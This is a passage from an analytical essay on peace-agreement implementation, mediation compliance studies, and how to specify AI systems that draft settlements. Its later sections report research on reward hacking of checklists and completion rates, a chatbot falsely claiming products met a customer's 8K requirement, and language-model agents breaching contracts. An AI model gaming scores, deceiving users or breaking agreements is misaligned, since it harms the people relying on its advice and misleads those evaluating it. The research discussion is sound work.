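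Hectares are also only a proxy for what farmers need, and they count towards the target even when those needs are unmet. In 2025, 19 women who were victims of the conflict received a plot in Córdoba that had belonged to a paramilitary leader. The UN found that a year later they were still waiting for the equipment to start their poultry farm. Other recipients face threats from armed groups that operate nearby.

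People's underlying needs are sometimes met faster than the commitments meant to address them. The accord set a goal of halving rural poverty within 15 years, using an index that covers several kinds of deprivation. On that index, the share of rural people in poverty fell from 38.6% in 2018 to 22.4% in 2025, a drop of about two fifths, while most of the rural reform was still incomplete. Roads and electricity built under the accord may have contributed, as may unrelated factors. The monitoring data can show whether the government met its commitments, but not whether meeting them reduced poverty.

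### Peace for whom?

More than 13,600 FARC members handed over their weapons, and in 2017 Colombia had its lowest murder rate in over three decades, according to MercoPress. The government and the FARC as an organisation have not gone back to war. By the usual measure of durability, the peace is a success after ten years, even though only a third of the agreement's promises have been kept.

People in the Colombian department of Cauca still face violence despite the success of the peace agreement with the FARC. A bomb killed 21 civilians on a main road there in April 2026. The group responsible, Estado Mayor Central, is a FARC dissident faction. After the FARC left, other groups moved into its former areas before the state arrived. The armed forces estimate that such groups now have about 29,000 members, up from about 13,000 in 2022, according to MercoPress.

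Whether this counts as the old war resuming depends on how a dataset defines the conflict. Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's negotiating team, took up arms again in 2019 and founded another faction, Segunda Marquetalia. A dataset that tracks the two signatories could record continued peace, while one that tracks fighting in the same regions could record a relapse. In the University of Notre Dame's comparative work, dissident groups are more likely to emerge when implementation is weak. Weak implementation may partly explain the dissident groups in Colombia, but some dissidents rejected the accord from the start, before the government had time to break any promises.

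By the UN's count in June 2026, attackers had killed 493 former FARC fighters since the signing, or about one for every 28 who disarmed. Five had been killed in 2026 by then, and 13 by September. Unlike the armed group in the ten-unit example, the FARC asked for protection, and the accord contains a system of security guarantees, but former fighters still went without the protection it promised. The government adopted a protection plan in 2025, but only seven departments and 11 municipalities had taken it up by June 2026, and funding was among the main problems.

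Colombians disagree about whether the accord's text or its implementation is to blame. De la Espriella considers the accord a mistake and has cut the budget of the special court that tries former guerrillas and soldiers. Juan Manuel Santos, who signed the accord as president, blames the failure to implement it. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, the researcher Roxanna Vigil argues that no government since his has been seriously committed to implementing it in full. The data fit Vigil's view fairly well, but they also fit the view that Santos promised more than later presidents could be expected to deliver. The rural reform alone accounts for about 85% of the estimated cost.

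Outsiders will soon know less about the weakest parts of the accord. The United Nations mission had stopped verifying the ethnic chapter by 31 October 2025, according to an earlier UN report (2026). When the Security Council renewed the mission in 2026, it also removed rural reform from the mandate, at the Colombian government's request and with American support. The Kroc Institute can still collect its own evidence, but a government that is behind on its promises has an obvious interest in less monitoring.

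Some evidence suggests that outside attention helps. The accord assigns international organisations to support particular stipulations, and the institute's researchers found that stipulations with more recorded support scored higher in each of the first five years. But they measured support by counting documented actions that involved both an organisation and the stipulation. A stipulation that nobody is acting on produces few actions to document, so some of the link results from how support was measured. Organisations may also prefer to join projects that are already going well.

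### What this means for AI-drafted agreements

People negotiated and wrote the agreements behind these findings, so any lesson for AI drafting is an inference. The safest inference is that a model trained on the texts of past agreements will learn what negotiators tend to promise. Many of those texts promise land reform, but their wording doesn't show that governments tend to fall behind on it. To learn that, the model would need implementation records, which exist in detail for only a few dozen accords.

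Records of how past peace agreements were carried out could make a drafting system more realistic. If the system proposes a promise that depends on ten years of spending by governments not yet elected, it could flag that such promises have a poor record and prompt the parties to say who will pay after the next election. The parties might then choose a smaller promise with a budget attached, or schedule the most important part first. This is a reasonable use of the data because it requires only that the pattern continue, not that anyone know exactly what causes it.

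Training a system to maximise the predicted completion rate would be much less reasonable. Suppose a draft contains one promise, to give land to 10,000 families, and the government doesn't keep it. The completion rate is zero. If the system adds five more promises (pass a land law, choose a director, form a commission, rent an office and publish a plan) and the government keeps all five, the rate rises to 83%, but the families still have no land. The system could raise the rate to 100% by leaving out the promise of land.

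The same caution applies to durability. A developer who taught a system to stop offering cabinet posts because they had no measurable effect on how long peace lasted would be reading far too much into these studies. The system might also learn to favour terms that suit whichever side could restart the war, because theirs is the fighting that the datasets record.

None of the three datasets measures what the parties needed when they signed. Together, they record whether an agreement mentioned land, how much the government delivered and whether the war resumed. Researchers would have had to ask the farmers at the time, and again some years later, to find out whether they wanted land or would have preferred a road and a police station.

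## Whether satisfied parties keep their agreements

Researchers can follow up with the same people much more easily after an ordinary dispute than after a war. They can telephone neighbours, tradesmen and new employees some months later and ask whether the other side kept its word. The results give some idea of how well satisfaction scores given at signing, like those collected after an AI mediator revised the web-domain deals, predict whether parties keep their agreements.

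### Neighbours, months later

Pruitt and colleagues (1993), in *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, analysed what people said in 73 recorded community mediation sessions in Buffalo, New York. They interviewed the disputants straight after the session and again four to eight months later. The quality of an agreement, meaning how far it solved the immediate problems, was unrelated to long-term success, which included whether the parties complied.

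These 73 sessions suggest that a vague agreement, such as a promise between neighbours to be considerate about a barking dog, is as likely to hold as one that specifies exactly when the dog will stay indoors. However, the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect of specificity, because with 73 cases a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be distinguishable from chance.

The measure also covered only immediate problems. If one neighbour's underlying grievance is that the other looks down on them, even a perfect timetable for the dog won't resolve it. The result could therefore mean that terms matter little or that these terms dealt with the wrong problems.

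*Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation* covers 73 hearings at two centres in New York State and measures whether the parties agreed, met their goals and were satisfied on the day. Success was more likely when the disputants worked on the problem together, and less likely when they were hostile. Behaviour during the hearing therefore gives some guidance about who will leave with a deal they like, but separate evidence is needed on whether they will still be keeping it six months later.

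### Who pays after a small claim

Payments are easier to check than relations between neighbours. McEwen and Maiman (1984), in *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, compared what defendants in Maine paid after mediation and after trial. The claims were for $800 or less, and most mediations took 20 to 40 minutes. Interviewers spoke to the parties four to eight weeks after the case and, if the defendant had not yet paid in full, tried again six to eighteen months after it. In 316 cases, the defendant owed something:

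| How the case ended | Cases | Paid in full | Paid part | Paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated settlement | 114 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Settlement the parties negotiated alone | 29 | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| Trial after a failed mediation | 36 | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| Trial only | 137 | 45% | 20% | 35% |

The courts did not assign cases at random, so cooperative people might have been more likely to choose mediation. McEwen and Maiman answer this objection well by pointing out that many litigants had no choice, because the judge sent them to a mediator or no mediator was free. Of the defendants whom the court sent to mediation, 78% paid in full, compared with 82% of those who chose it.

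McEwen and Maiman attribute much of the gap to consent, since people who have agreed to pay may feel bound in a way that people under orders do not. But the defendants in the 29 private settlements also consented, and they paid in full barely more often than defendants who went straight to trial. Businesses pay more reliably than individuals, but the gap remains among individuals alone, with 73% paying in full after mediation, 40% after a private settlement and 36% after a trial. The mediator therefore seems to add something beyond consent, although the private settlements are few and some defendants counted as partial payers only because their instalments had not finished.

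Some of what mediators add to compliance comes from the settlement terms. Defendants agreed to pay immediately or the same day in 35% of mediated and negotiated settlements, whereas only 9% of judgments had such an arrangement. A defendant who pays immediately can't default later. Without these cases, the gap in full payment between agreed and imposed outcomes shrinks from 26 percentage points to 17.

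Mediated settlements were also smaller, averaging 55% of the claim against 80% for judgments, and a smaller debt is easier to pay. If people who pay part of a debt pay half of it on average, these figures imply that plaintiffs collect only slightly more after mediation (roughly 48% of their claim) than after a trial (44%), despite much higher compliance.

In 14 cases, the plaintiff had to do something too, and all 14 defendants complied in full. McEwen and Maiman give the example of an installer who sues for payment on a faulty swimming pool and agrees to repair it. Such a settlement gives the defendant what they originally wanted, and once the pool works, the defendant has no excuse for not paying. Fourteen cases are not many, but they are the best sign in the Maine data that parties carry out terms that serve both sides.

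### Debts the defendant already admitted

Vidmar (1984), in *The Small Claims Court*, proposed a different explanation, based on a court in Ontario. Mediation might look effective simply because it gets the debts that are easier to settle and collect. Suppose a garage sues a driver for $750 and the driver admits owing $500, so only $250 is in dispute. The driver is more likely to settle than someone who denies the whole debt, and also more likely to pay, having accepted all along that some money was due. In the Ontario court, 26% of cases with a partial admission went to trial, compared with 49% of cases where the defendant denied everything.

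McEwen and Maiman (1986), in *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics for Outcome*, replied by reanalysing Vidmar's own figures. These are the shares of defendants who paid at least something:

| What the defendant admitted before the hearing | Settled at the mediation hearing | Lost at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the debt | 93% of 30 | 84% of 17 |
| None of it | 100% of 8 | 48% of 29 |

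Admitting part of the debt does seem to make payment more likely after a trial. But the advantage of settling is largest among defendants who admitted nothing, and Vidmar's explanation cannot apply to them. That group of eight people is weak evidence for any conclusion, although nine others who denied everything and settled after the hearing also all paid something. In McEwen and Maiman's new data from Maine, 84% of the defendants who paid after mediation did so without further legal action, compared with 51% of those who paid after a trial.

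Vidmar (1987) responded in *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes* by describing what happened in the 204 mediations and 73 trials his team observed. Mediators hinted, sometimes not very subtly, that defendants needed to pay and could face sanctions if they didn't. Nobody discussed payment in the trials. Some defendants may therefore have paid because a mediator had warned them, rather than because they had consented in the usual sense.

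Vidmar accepted that consent might also play a part and that neither set of data could separate the explanations. That seems right. If warnings and payment plans account for most of mediation's effect on compliance, a judge could get much of the same benefit by spending two minutes on how and when the defendant will pay.

### Does a settlement that feels fair get paid?

McEwen and Maiman also asked defendants whether the outcome was fair. The table gives the share who complied in full:

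| | Thought the outcome fair | Thought it unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Mediated or negotiated settlement | 83% | 75% |
| Judgment after trial | 63% | 46% |

Defendants who agreed to a settlement they considered unfair still paid more often than defendants who lost in court and thought the judgment fair. Among those who had agreed, payment rates for the "fair" and "unfair" groups differed by eight percentage points, which chance could easily produce in groups of about 74 and 40. When McEwen and Maiman analysed agreed and imposed outcomes together, defendants who thought the outcome unfair were less likely to pay anything. After they adjusted for fairness, payment terms and the defendant's income, an agreed outcome still raised the chance of some payment by about 11 percentage points.

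However, 73% of the mediated defendants had already paid in full by the first interview, so their fairness ratings were not forecasts of whether they would pay. Some may have decided that the deal was fair because they had already paid and did not want to think they had paid too much.

Later research is less favourable to mediation. For *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*, Wissler (1995) interviewed litigants 6 to 12 weeks after their court date. They considered the mediation process fairer and more satisfying than trial, but defendants paid in full almost equally often, 62% of the time after mediation and 60% after trial. Payment did not depend on whether the defendant had admitted liability, and it was not significantly related to the defendant's satisfaction or sense of fairness. Defendants paid a larger share when they owed less, and Wissler suggests that the terms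 and the ability to pay may matter more than the process.

Satisfaction could still be linked to payment even though the result was not significant. Before correction for the number of comparisons, satisfaction with the process had a correlation of 0.26 with payment. If half of all defendants were satisfied and 60% paid, a correlation of that size would mean that 73% of the satisfied defendants paid, compared with 47% of the others. That difference would be useful for predicting payment, but a sample of about 64 defendants is too small to show whether it is real. Satisfaction with the outcome, which is closer to what most people mean by being happy with a deal, had a weaker link to payment.

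Plaintiffs showed a much stronger link, with a correlation of 0.77 between feeling that the dispute was really settled and the share of the money they received. The most likely reason is that being paid makes people feel that a dispute is over. A survey of plaintiffs taken after the money is due will therefore mostly measure whether they were paid.

Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes*, which pools earlier research, reports that mediation had a small average advantage in perceived compliance, with an effect size of 0.16 across five studies. One would expect roughly this result if mediation helps in some courts and makes little difference in others.

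### When keeping the deal takes effort

Parties' feelings about an agreement can matter more in employment than in debt repayment, because an employee can follow every term of a contract and still do as little as possible, while a debtor has either paid or not.

Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, surveyed people about their job offer negotiations and again a year later. Those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their job, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had negotiated had no apparent effect on their satisfaction or their inclination to leave.

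The survey measured whether people intended to leave, not whether they actually left. Cheerful people may also rate both their negotiation and their job highly, without either affecting the other. And if most of the offers were similar, any effect of the terms would have been hard to detect.

*The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which people negotiated twice. Those who felt better after the first round got better individual and joint results in the second, even after the researchers adjusted for the first round's economic results. They were also keener to negotiate with the same person again.

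In *Getting to less*, Hart and Schweitzer (2020) measured how much work people did after their wage was set. In the first experiment, 211 people believed that another participant was employing them to count the letter "e" in strings of random letters. Some negotiated the wage by text chat, while others received an offer of 250 points, worth $5. The employer, who was really working for the researchers, opened at 150 points and went up to 250, so both groups ended with nearly the same wage. Workers could stop at any time without losing pay, and the employer supposedly earned 5 points for each correct string.

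Those who had haggled completed 24.7 strings on average, and the others completed 34.2. In a second experiment, 162 people wrote short essays for their employer. The hagglers wrote 96 words and the others 133. In both experiments, hagglers saw more conflict between themselves and the employer, and this perception statistically accounted for much of the difference in output.

In the first experiment, haggling lowered the average wage by about 8 points and the value of the work the employer received by about 48 points. Every worker was entitled to stop early, so nobody broke the agreement, and a compliance record would have shown a perfect score in both groups.

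The comparison is slightly biased against negotiation. Workers with a fixed wage got 250 points immediately, while those who negotiated first saw an offer of 150 and had to push for the rest. Some of them may have resented the low offer rather than the haggling. Hart and Schweitzer later ran an experiment in which the workers made the first offer, and they report that negotiating can also reduce effort when people bargain face to face or have room for joint gains. But the participants were strangers doing a dull task for a few minutes, whereas a builder who hopes for a recommendation has better reasons to work hard.

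Talking before a deal can also help parties carry it out. *After the deal* (Mislin, Campagna and Bottom, 2011) reports two experiments in which people negotiated an employment contract. In the first, vigorous implementation depended on trust, which conversation helped to build, and on a sufficient contingent contract, one whose payments depend on later events. In the second, the researchers put employees in a good mood, which made them carry out the contract more willingly, but this effect depended on the form of the contract.

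Negative feelings can also make a party more cooperative. Campagna, Mislin and Bottom (2019) found that negotiators who had used anger as a tactic felt guilty and less trusted, and then cooperated more in carrying out the deal, even when doing so left them worse off. Hart and Schweitzer cite earlier experiments in which people who had been the target of anger were more likely to drop an agreed deal for a competing offer. An angry outburst can therefore make the person who used it more likely to keep the agreement, while making the other party less likely to.

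### What a rating can forecast

When a settlement requires a single payment, a high satisfaction rating at signing is weak evidence that the debtor will pay. The amount, the due date and the debtor's bank balance are probably better predictors, and no prediction is needed if the debtor pays on the spot. A rating deserves more weight when the parties must keep working together, because feelings about a negotiation seem to predict whether people want to stay and deal with each other again. Even then, most of the evidence comes from measures of attitudes and short experiments, and it concerns feelings about the whole negotiation, not just approval of the agreement's text.

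It is harder to tell whether these effects come from the process or the terms. Hart and Schweitzer come closest to isolating the process, because effort differed even though wages were nearly equal. *Child custody mediation and litigation* (2001), the longest follow-up, tracked families whom researchers had randomly assigned to mediate or litigate. Twelve years later, parents who did not live with their children were more involved in their lives if they had mediated rather than litigated, and the extra involvement had not led to more conflict with the other parent. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed from the start. But mediation may have changed both how the parents talked and what they agreed to, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

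These results also provide little evidence about mediation built around the parties' interests, because most of the mediators did not practice it. McEwen and Maiman note that small claims mediators rarely looked for the underlying causes of a dispute. In the courts Wissler studied, 60% of the people who settled in mediation said that very few solutions came up. The small claims research mostly tests the effect of a half-hour conversation and a practical payment plan.

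Pruitt and colleagues found that better terms don't last longer, in the nearest thing to a test of the question, but their finding rests on 73 sessions and a measure of immediate problems. The 14 settlements in Maine with duties on both sides suggest the opposite. Neither result is strong enough to settle the question, so a developer who assumes that parties will keep terms that serve their interests is relying more on theory than on follow-up data.

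## How to specify a system that drafts settlements

A developer has to decide what a drafting system should aim for long before any follow-up data are available. The simplest aim is to get every party to agree, but parties can agree to settlements that don't serve their interests. Each design choice below addresses one way this happens. Each also has a drawback, usually that the parties are less likely to sign or have more work to do.

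### Reading demands as evidence

When an armed group asks for payment and a faster release of prisoners, a literal mediator assumes that the group wants nothing else, and so cuts the guards. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that robots treat a stated goal as evidence about what a person wants, and interpret it in light of the situations that the person had in mind.

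In their example, an engineer called Alice tells a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind. The robot then comes across lava, which her instructions don't mention, and a literal robot may drive straight into it. But on Alice's maps, instructions that forbade lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour as the ones she wrote. Her silence therefore tells the robot nothing about whether lava is safe. In symbols,

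P(true goal | stated goal) ∝ P(stated goal | true goal) × P(true goal)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the first term on the right proportional to exp(β*V*). *V* is how well the stated goal would have served the true one in the situations Alice had in mind, and β is how good they assume she is at writing instructions. The robot draws a sample of likely true goals and picks the route whose worst outcome across those goals is best. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as avoiding actions whose value varies a lot from one plausible goal to another.

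In simulations, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. It did worse when a classifier that had never seen lava labelled the terrain first, because the robot then had to infer the true goal from behaviour planned on those labels instead of the raw observations.

The armed group is in much the same position as Alice. It worked out its demands while it still had its weapons, when guards would have added little. Its silence about guards is therefore weak evidence about what it will need after it disarms.

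### Drafting for the worst case

Suppose the mediator considers three possibilities: the group wants only what it asked for, it also needs guards, or it also needs land for the fighters' families. A draft now divides the ten units among payment, timetable, guards and land, (*p*, *t*, *g*, *l*). It must still pass the group's tests, which require *p* to be at least 4 and *t* at least 3. The draft is worth √*p* + √*t*, plus √*g* if the group needs guards or √*l* if it needs land.

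The mediator first finds the best draft for each possibility. If the group needs nothing more, that is (5, 5, 0, 0), worth 4.47. If it needs guards, it is (4, 3, 3, 0), worth 5.46, and if it needs land, (4, 3, 0, 3) is worth the same. The mediator then works out how far each draft falls short of those figures:

| Draft (*p*, *t*, *g*, *l*) | Shortfall if the group needs nothing more | Shortfall if it needs guards | Shortfall if it needs land | Largest shortfall |
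|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 1, 0) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| (4, 3, 3, 0) | 0.74 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| (4, 4, 1, 1) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The mediator chooses (4, 4, 1, 1), and no other division reduces the largest shortfall by more than 0.01. Since the group actually needs guards, this draft is worth 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.00 to it, compared with 4.47 for the literal mediator's draft.

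That is an improvement, but 5.00 only equals the value of staying armed. The unit allocated to land was wasted. If the mediator asks about land and the group says it doesn't need any, the land column can be dropped and the best choice becomes (4.5, 4.5, 1, 0), worth 5.24. Worst-case drafting gives up more value with each possibility it has to cover, so a system that guards against every possibility will give each party a little of everything and not much of what it needs.

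The calculation uses shortfalls because raw values would bring back the original mistake. A group that needs nothing more never values a draft more than any other group does, so a mediator that maximised the lowest raw value would choose (5, 5, 0, 0) again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that worst-case planning generally needs a reference point. They tried the robot's starting position, its usual behaviour on the training maps and the other routes available. Its behaviour on the training maps worked best, though they expected the right choice to vary with the situation. In a settlement, the outside option is equivalent to the starting position. A system that used it as the reference point would recommend no deal whenever it was very unsure, which is reasonable for two neighbours arguing over a fence but dangerous when no deal means war.

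The method can't protect an interest that is missing from the list, such as an amnesty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that people make honest, unsystematic mistakes when they state their goals. The shop owner hid the launch date deliberately, so a mediator would need a different model of why parties leave things out.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid listing the possible interests. They assume only that the score and the true value have a correlation of *r* across some ordinary way of behaving. If the system never does anything entirely outside that ordinary behaviour, then

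true improvement ≥ *r* × *G* − √(1 − *r*²) × *D*

where *G* is the gain in the score and *D* is how far the system departs from ordinary behaviour in ways that the gain doesn't account for. Suppose *G* and *D* are both 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the true improvement is at least 0.2. With a correlation of 0.6, the result could be a loss of 0.2.

Liu and colleagues trained systems to maximise this lower bound in five simulated tasks, including traffic control and pandemic policy, and got better worst-case results than an earlier method. A version that also relied on a list of relevant features lost some of its advantage when the list was wrong. They had to search for a suitable *r* in each task and chose values ranging from 0.3 to 0.9.

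A designer could take past settlements as the norm and penalise a drafting system for departing from them. This would discourage strange drafts like (5, 5, 0), but it would also discourage inventive ones. For example, it would favour the usual solution of cutting the orange in half over giving one child the juice and the other the rind.

### Promises that parties can and will keep

A draft should leave every party better off keeping the agreement than breaking it at each stage of the timetable, not only at signing. The system can list the stages and estimate how each party would fare at each one by complying and by breaking the agreement. If a party would do better by breaking it at any stage, the system can reorder the steps, add a guarantee or increase what that party gets for complying.

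This test addresses agreements that suit everyone until one side disarms. Its estimates will be rough, since a government won't tell a mediator what it would gain from a surprise attack. A strict test would also reject some deals that would have held through trust. It seems better for the system to tell the parties which stage looks fragile than to discard the draft.

Parties must also be able to do what they promise. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calls a contract satisfiable if parties who try to keep it will succeed with a probability of at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. If a caterer promises ten weekly deliveries and has a 97% chance of making each one, it has a 26% chance of breaking the contract despite doing everything right. A clause that allows one late delivery at a discount would remove most of that risk.

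Sajja and colleagues had language models play a supplier and a customer who negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out, while prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. When there was little uncertainty, the models agreed on good contracts. In one very uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings reached a contract that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. The models didn't add clauses for contingencies unless the researchers prompted them to. They also broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90% of runs, and kept doing so when the terms became easier to meet. Instructions or incentives not to cheat cut this to between 2.8 and 13.1%, but significantly reduced profit.

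These models were bargaining for themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a neutral mediator would leave out contingencies. Asking for them explicitly takes almost no effort, though. The breaches matter more if companies start using AI agents to carry out the contracts as well.

### Duties, dates and someone to decide what the words mean

"The company will take reasonable steps to reduce smoke" is easy to sign but likely to cause disputes. A better draft requires the company to fit a particular filter by 1 March and put the money for it in escrow at signing. Escrow would have protected the factory's neighbours when the company ran out of money. The draft also names the inspector who will measure the smoke in April, and an arbitrator who will rule within 14 days if the two sides disagree about what a reading means.

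Before anyone signs, a system can check for hidden disagreement by asking each party privately what a clause would require in a few concrete cases. If a mediator had asked the Ulster Unionists and Sinn Féin whether weapons had to be handed over before power-sharing began, their answers would have differed.

A party may refuse to sign a settlement with precise terms. Where precision would prevent any agreement, the system can write into the text that the parties have not settled the point, that they will settle it by a certain date, and that a stated rule applies until then. Some parties will reject even that, and the mediator should then at least tell them that they are choosing ambiguity and who gains from delay.

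### Providing for revision

No draft can cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* gives the example of a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee every event, because some terms aren't worth writing and because no court could verify whether others were met. Parties also leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later or want a third party to decide.

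Human contracts leave out terms too, but they still work because law and custom supply many of them. A person hired to move boxes will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, because they expect to pay for it or lose the job if they break it. Two firms sharing a warehouse can also rely on law and custom. A government and a rebel army may share few customs and have no court they both trust, so their agreement has to name the body that will fill its gaps.

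It should also set dates for review. The main danger at a review is what economists call hold-up. The original contract determines each side's bargaining position when they renegotiate, so the rule for what happens if a review fails matters as much as the review. Suppose the guards go home after two years unless both sides agree to keep them. By then the group has no weapons, and the government can demand almost anything in return for agreeing. If the guards instead stay until both sides agree to remove them, the government loses that leverage.

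Reviews make every promise a little less firm, and a party that regrets the deal will use them to try to get out of it. Limiting each review to named subjects reduces this problem, but it also prevents the parties from revising anything they didn't think to name.

### Judging a settlement after its consequences

Systems that learn from ratings usually get them too early. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates the advice immediately is rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely told a customer that two products had the 8K resolution the customer required.

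An alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds a step before the rating. A language model simulates what happens after a shopper decides, such as whether the product meets the shopper's requirement, and the evaluator rates the chatbot's advice knowing the simulated outcome. The simulation can be independent of the chatbot's sales talk, so that raising false hopes doesn't improve the rating even if the simulation is inaccurate.

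Language models supplied the ratings for training. Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

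True benefit was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. The first row is striking for anyone who builds AI mediators, because a company that surveyed its customers on the day would have seen no meaningful difference between a chatbot that harmed them on average and one that helped.

A settlement system could learn in the same way. It would simulate the two years after a draft takes effect, show the parties or their stand-ins what happened, and only then collect their ratings. A disarmament deal is harder to simulate than the purchase of a television, which either has 8K resolution or doesn't, because the deal unfolds through thousands of decisions. Liang and colleagues accept that long, multi-stage processes will need more adaptive simulations. If the simulation leaves out an attack on disarmed fighters, a draft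 without guards will look fine even in hindsight.

Shoppers who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products, so their second rating could not reflect a good product they had missed. A party that rejects a good settlement would be just as poorly informed about what it turned down. Follow-up interviews with real parties avoid the simulator's blind spots, but they take years, and the answers partly reflect luck. For example, a farmer may condemn a fair land deal because of a later flood.

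### Scores that invite padding

A developer who distrusts the parties' ratings may be tempted to score the text instead. Williams (2020), in *PASS*, offers what looks like a suitable measure, the Peace Agreement Strength Scores. They cover civil war agreements from 1975 to 2018 and rely mainly on which of 28 provisions each text contains. The model is

P(agreement *i* contains provision *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ*ⱼ*(θ*ᵢ* − α*ⱼ*)))

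where θ is the strength of the agreement, α is the strength at which it has an even chance of containing the provision, and γ is how sharply the provision separates strong agreements from weak ones. For a ceasefire, α is 0.09 and γ is 1.1, so an agreement of strength 0.09 has a 50% chance of including one, and an agreement of strength 1.09 has a 75% chance.

Williams built the scores so that scholars could measure an agreement's strength at signing without looking at how long it lasted. They would be a very poor target for a drafting system. The model assumes that every γ is positive, so adding any provision raises the score. As Williams acknowledges, it also doesn't distinguish a protection that a rebel group insisted on from one that an outside mediator added.

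Even without padding, the scores are a poor guide to whether peace will last. Williams found no statistically significant link between strength and duration. South Sudan appears twice among the ten strongest agreements because the first one collapsed and the parties signed a "revitalised" version. Provisions may still help, since stronger agreements tend to come from harder conflicts. Each additional unit of strength was associated with an implementation score about 13 points higher out of 100, but only 30 agreements had the necessary data, and Williams advises caution.

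A provision is informative only because of how it got into the text. When enemies agree to merge their armies, somebody has usually given something up. A system can add the same clause in a second without anyone conceding anything, and once systems do this routinely, readers can infer very little from the clause.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show something similar with checklists. They trained a language model to answer medical questions, with a reward for each item on a list of criteria. Judges, all leading AI models, preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded the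 presence of something, and there was little penalty for saying too much or getting it wrong. An accurate grader didn't solve the problem, because the answers did contain the items.

Researchers have partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reduces the gaming by leaving out criteria at random during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria that must all hold together. Grouped this way, a promise of land would count only if the draft also contained a budget, a responsible office and a list of eligible families. This makes padding harder, though a system could still make up the budget.

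Economists would also suggest rewarding the measurable part less. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* cites their argument for paying teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores, so that they don't neglect what the test leaves out. For a drafting system, this means setting a threshold for acceptance and giving no extra reward for exceeding it. Provision counts are best kept out of the reward, but they can still prompt useful questions, such as whether an agreement needs a plan to protect former fighters when most similar agreements contain one.

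### Who decides what a party needs?

A system that infers unstated interests may override the stated ones. Many mediators would object to this on principle. *ProMediate* (2025) describes facilitative mediation as asking open questions and helping the parties find their own resolution, without proposing terms or judging the merits. Any system that drafts settlements already departs from this approach by proposing terms. Overriding stated interests also carries a practical risk. In 1978, a system that inferred that Egypt's real need was economic development might have offered aid in place of Sinai, and Sadat would have been right to walk out of the talks.

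This objection is strong when the system contradicts what a party said, but much weaker when the system infers something the party left unstated. The literal mediator also guesses at an unstated interest when it proposes (5, 5, 0), because it assumes guards are worth nothing to the group. Since the drafter has to guess, a sensible rule is to keep every stated minimum fixed and use inference only to choose among drafts that meet those minimums, as the worst-case calculation did. This rule still allows some paternalism. If the group truly wanted only money and its prisoners, (4, 4, 1, 1) leaves it 0.47 worse off in order to protect it from dangers it didn't face.

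The system can ask parties follow-up questions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected to be the key to using their method well. In the case of the ten units, for example, one question about land was worth 0.24 to the group. The system can concentrate on the questions whose answers would change the draft most, but a party can still hide things or agree with whatever the question suggests.

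A system can also show each party the interests it has inferred and invite corrections. Bergen and Kraus's interviewer already writes a report of the interests it has identified, but the report is for the human mediator. The interviewer also attaches a confidence score to each of its 11 predictions about the person, which could help that person find errors. But people find it easier to correct a wrong line than to notice a missing one, so a party may approve an incomplete list. A government's enemies would also want to obtain a written summary of what it fears most.

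Every design should keep each party's veto, because it protects people even when the system has misunderstood them completely. But a veto guarantees them only what they would get without a settlement, which may be terrible. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* uses a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice in practice. A tenant with an eighty-page draft and no lawyer has the formal authority to reject it but very little real authority over its terms.

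Asking the parties about their interests and showing them a list of those interests make the veto more useful, because a party that has just corrected the list knows what to look for in the draft. All three safeguards protect only the people the system consults. The union's negotiating committee can answer questions, correct the list and refuse to sign, but the apprentices can do none of these unless somebody includes them.

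## How to evaluate a settlement system beyond the acceptance rate

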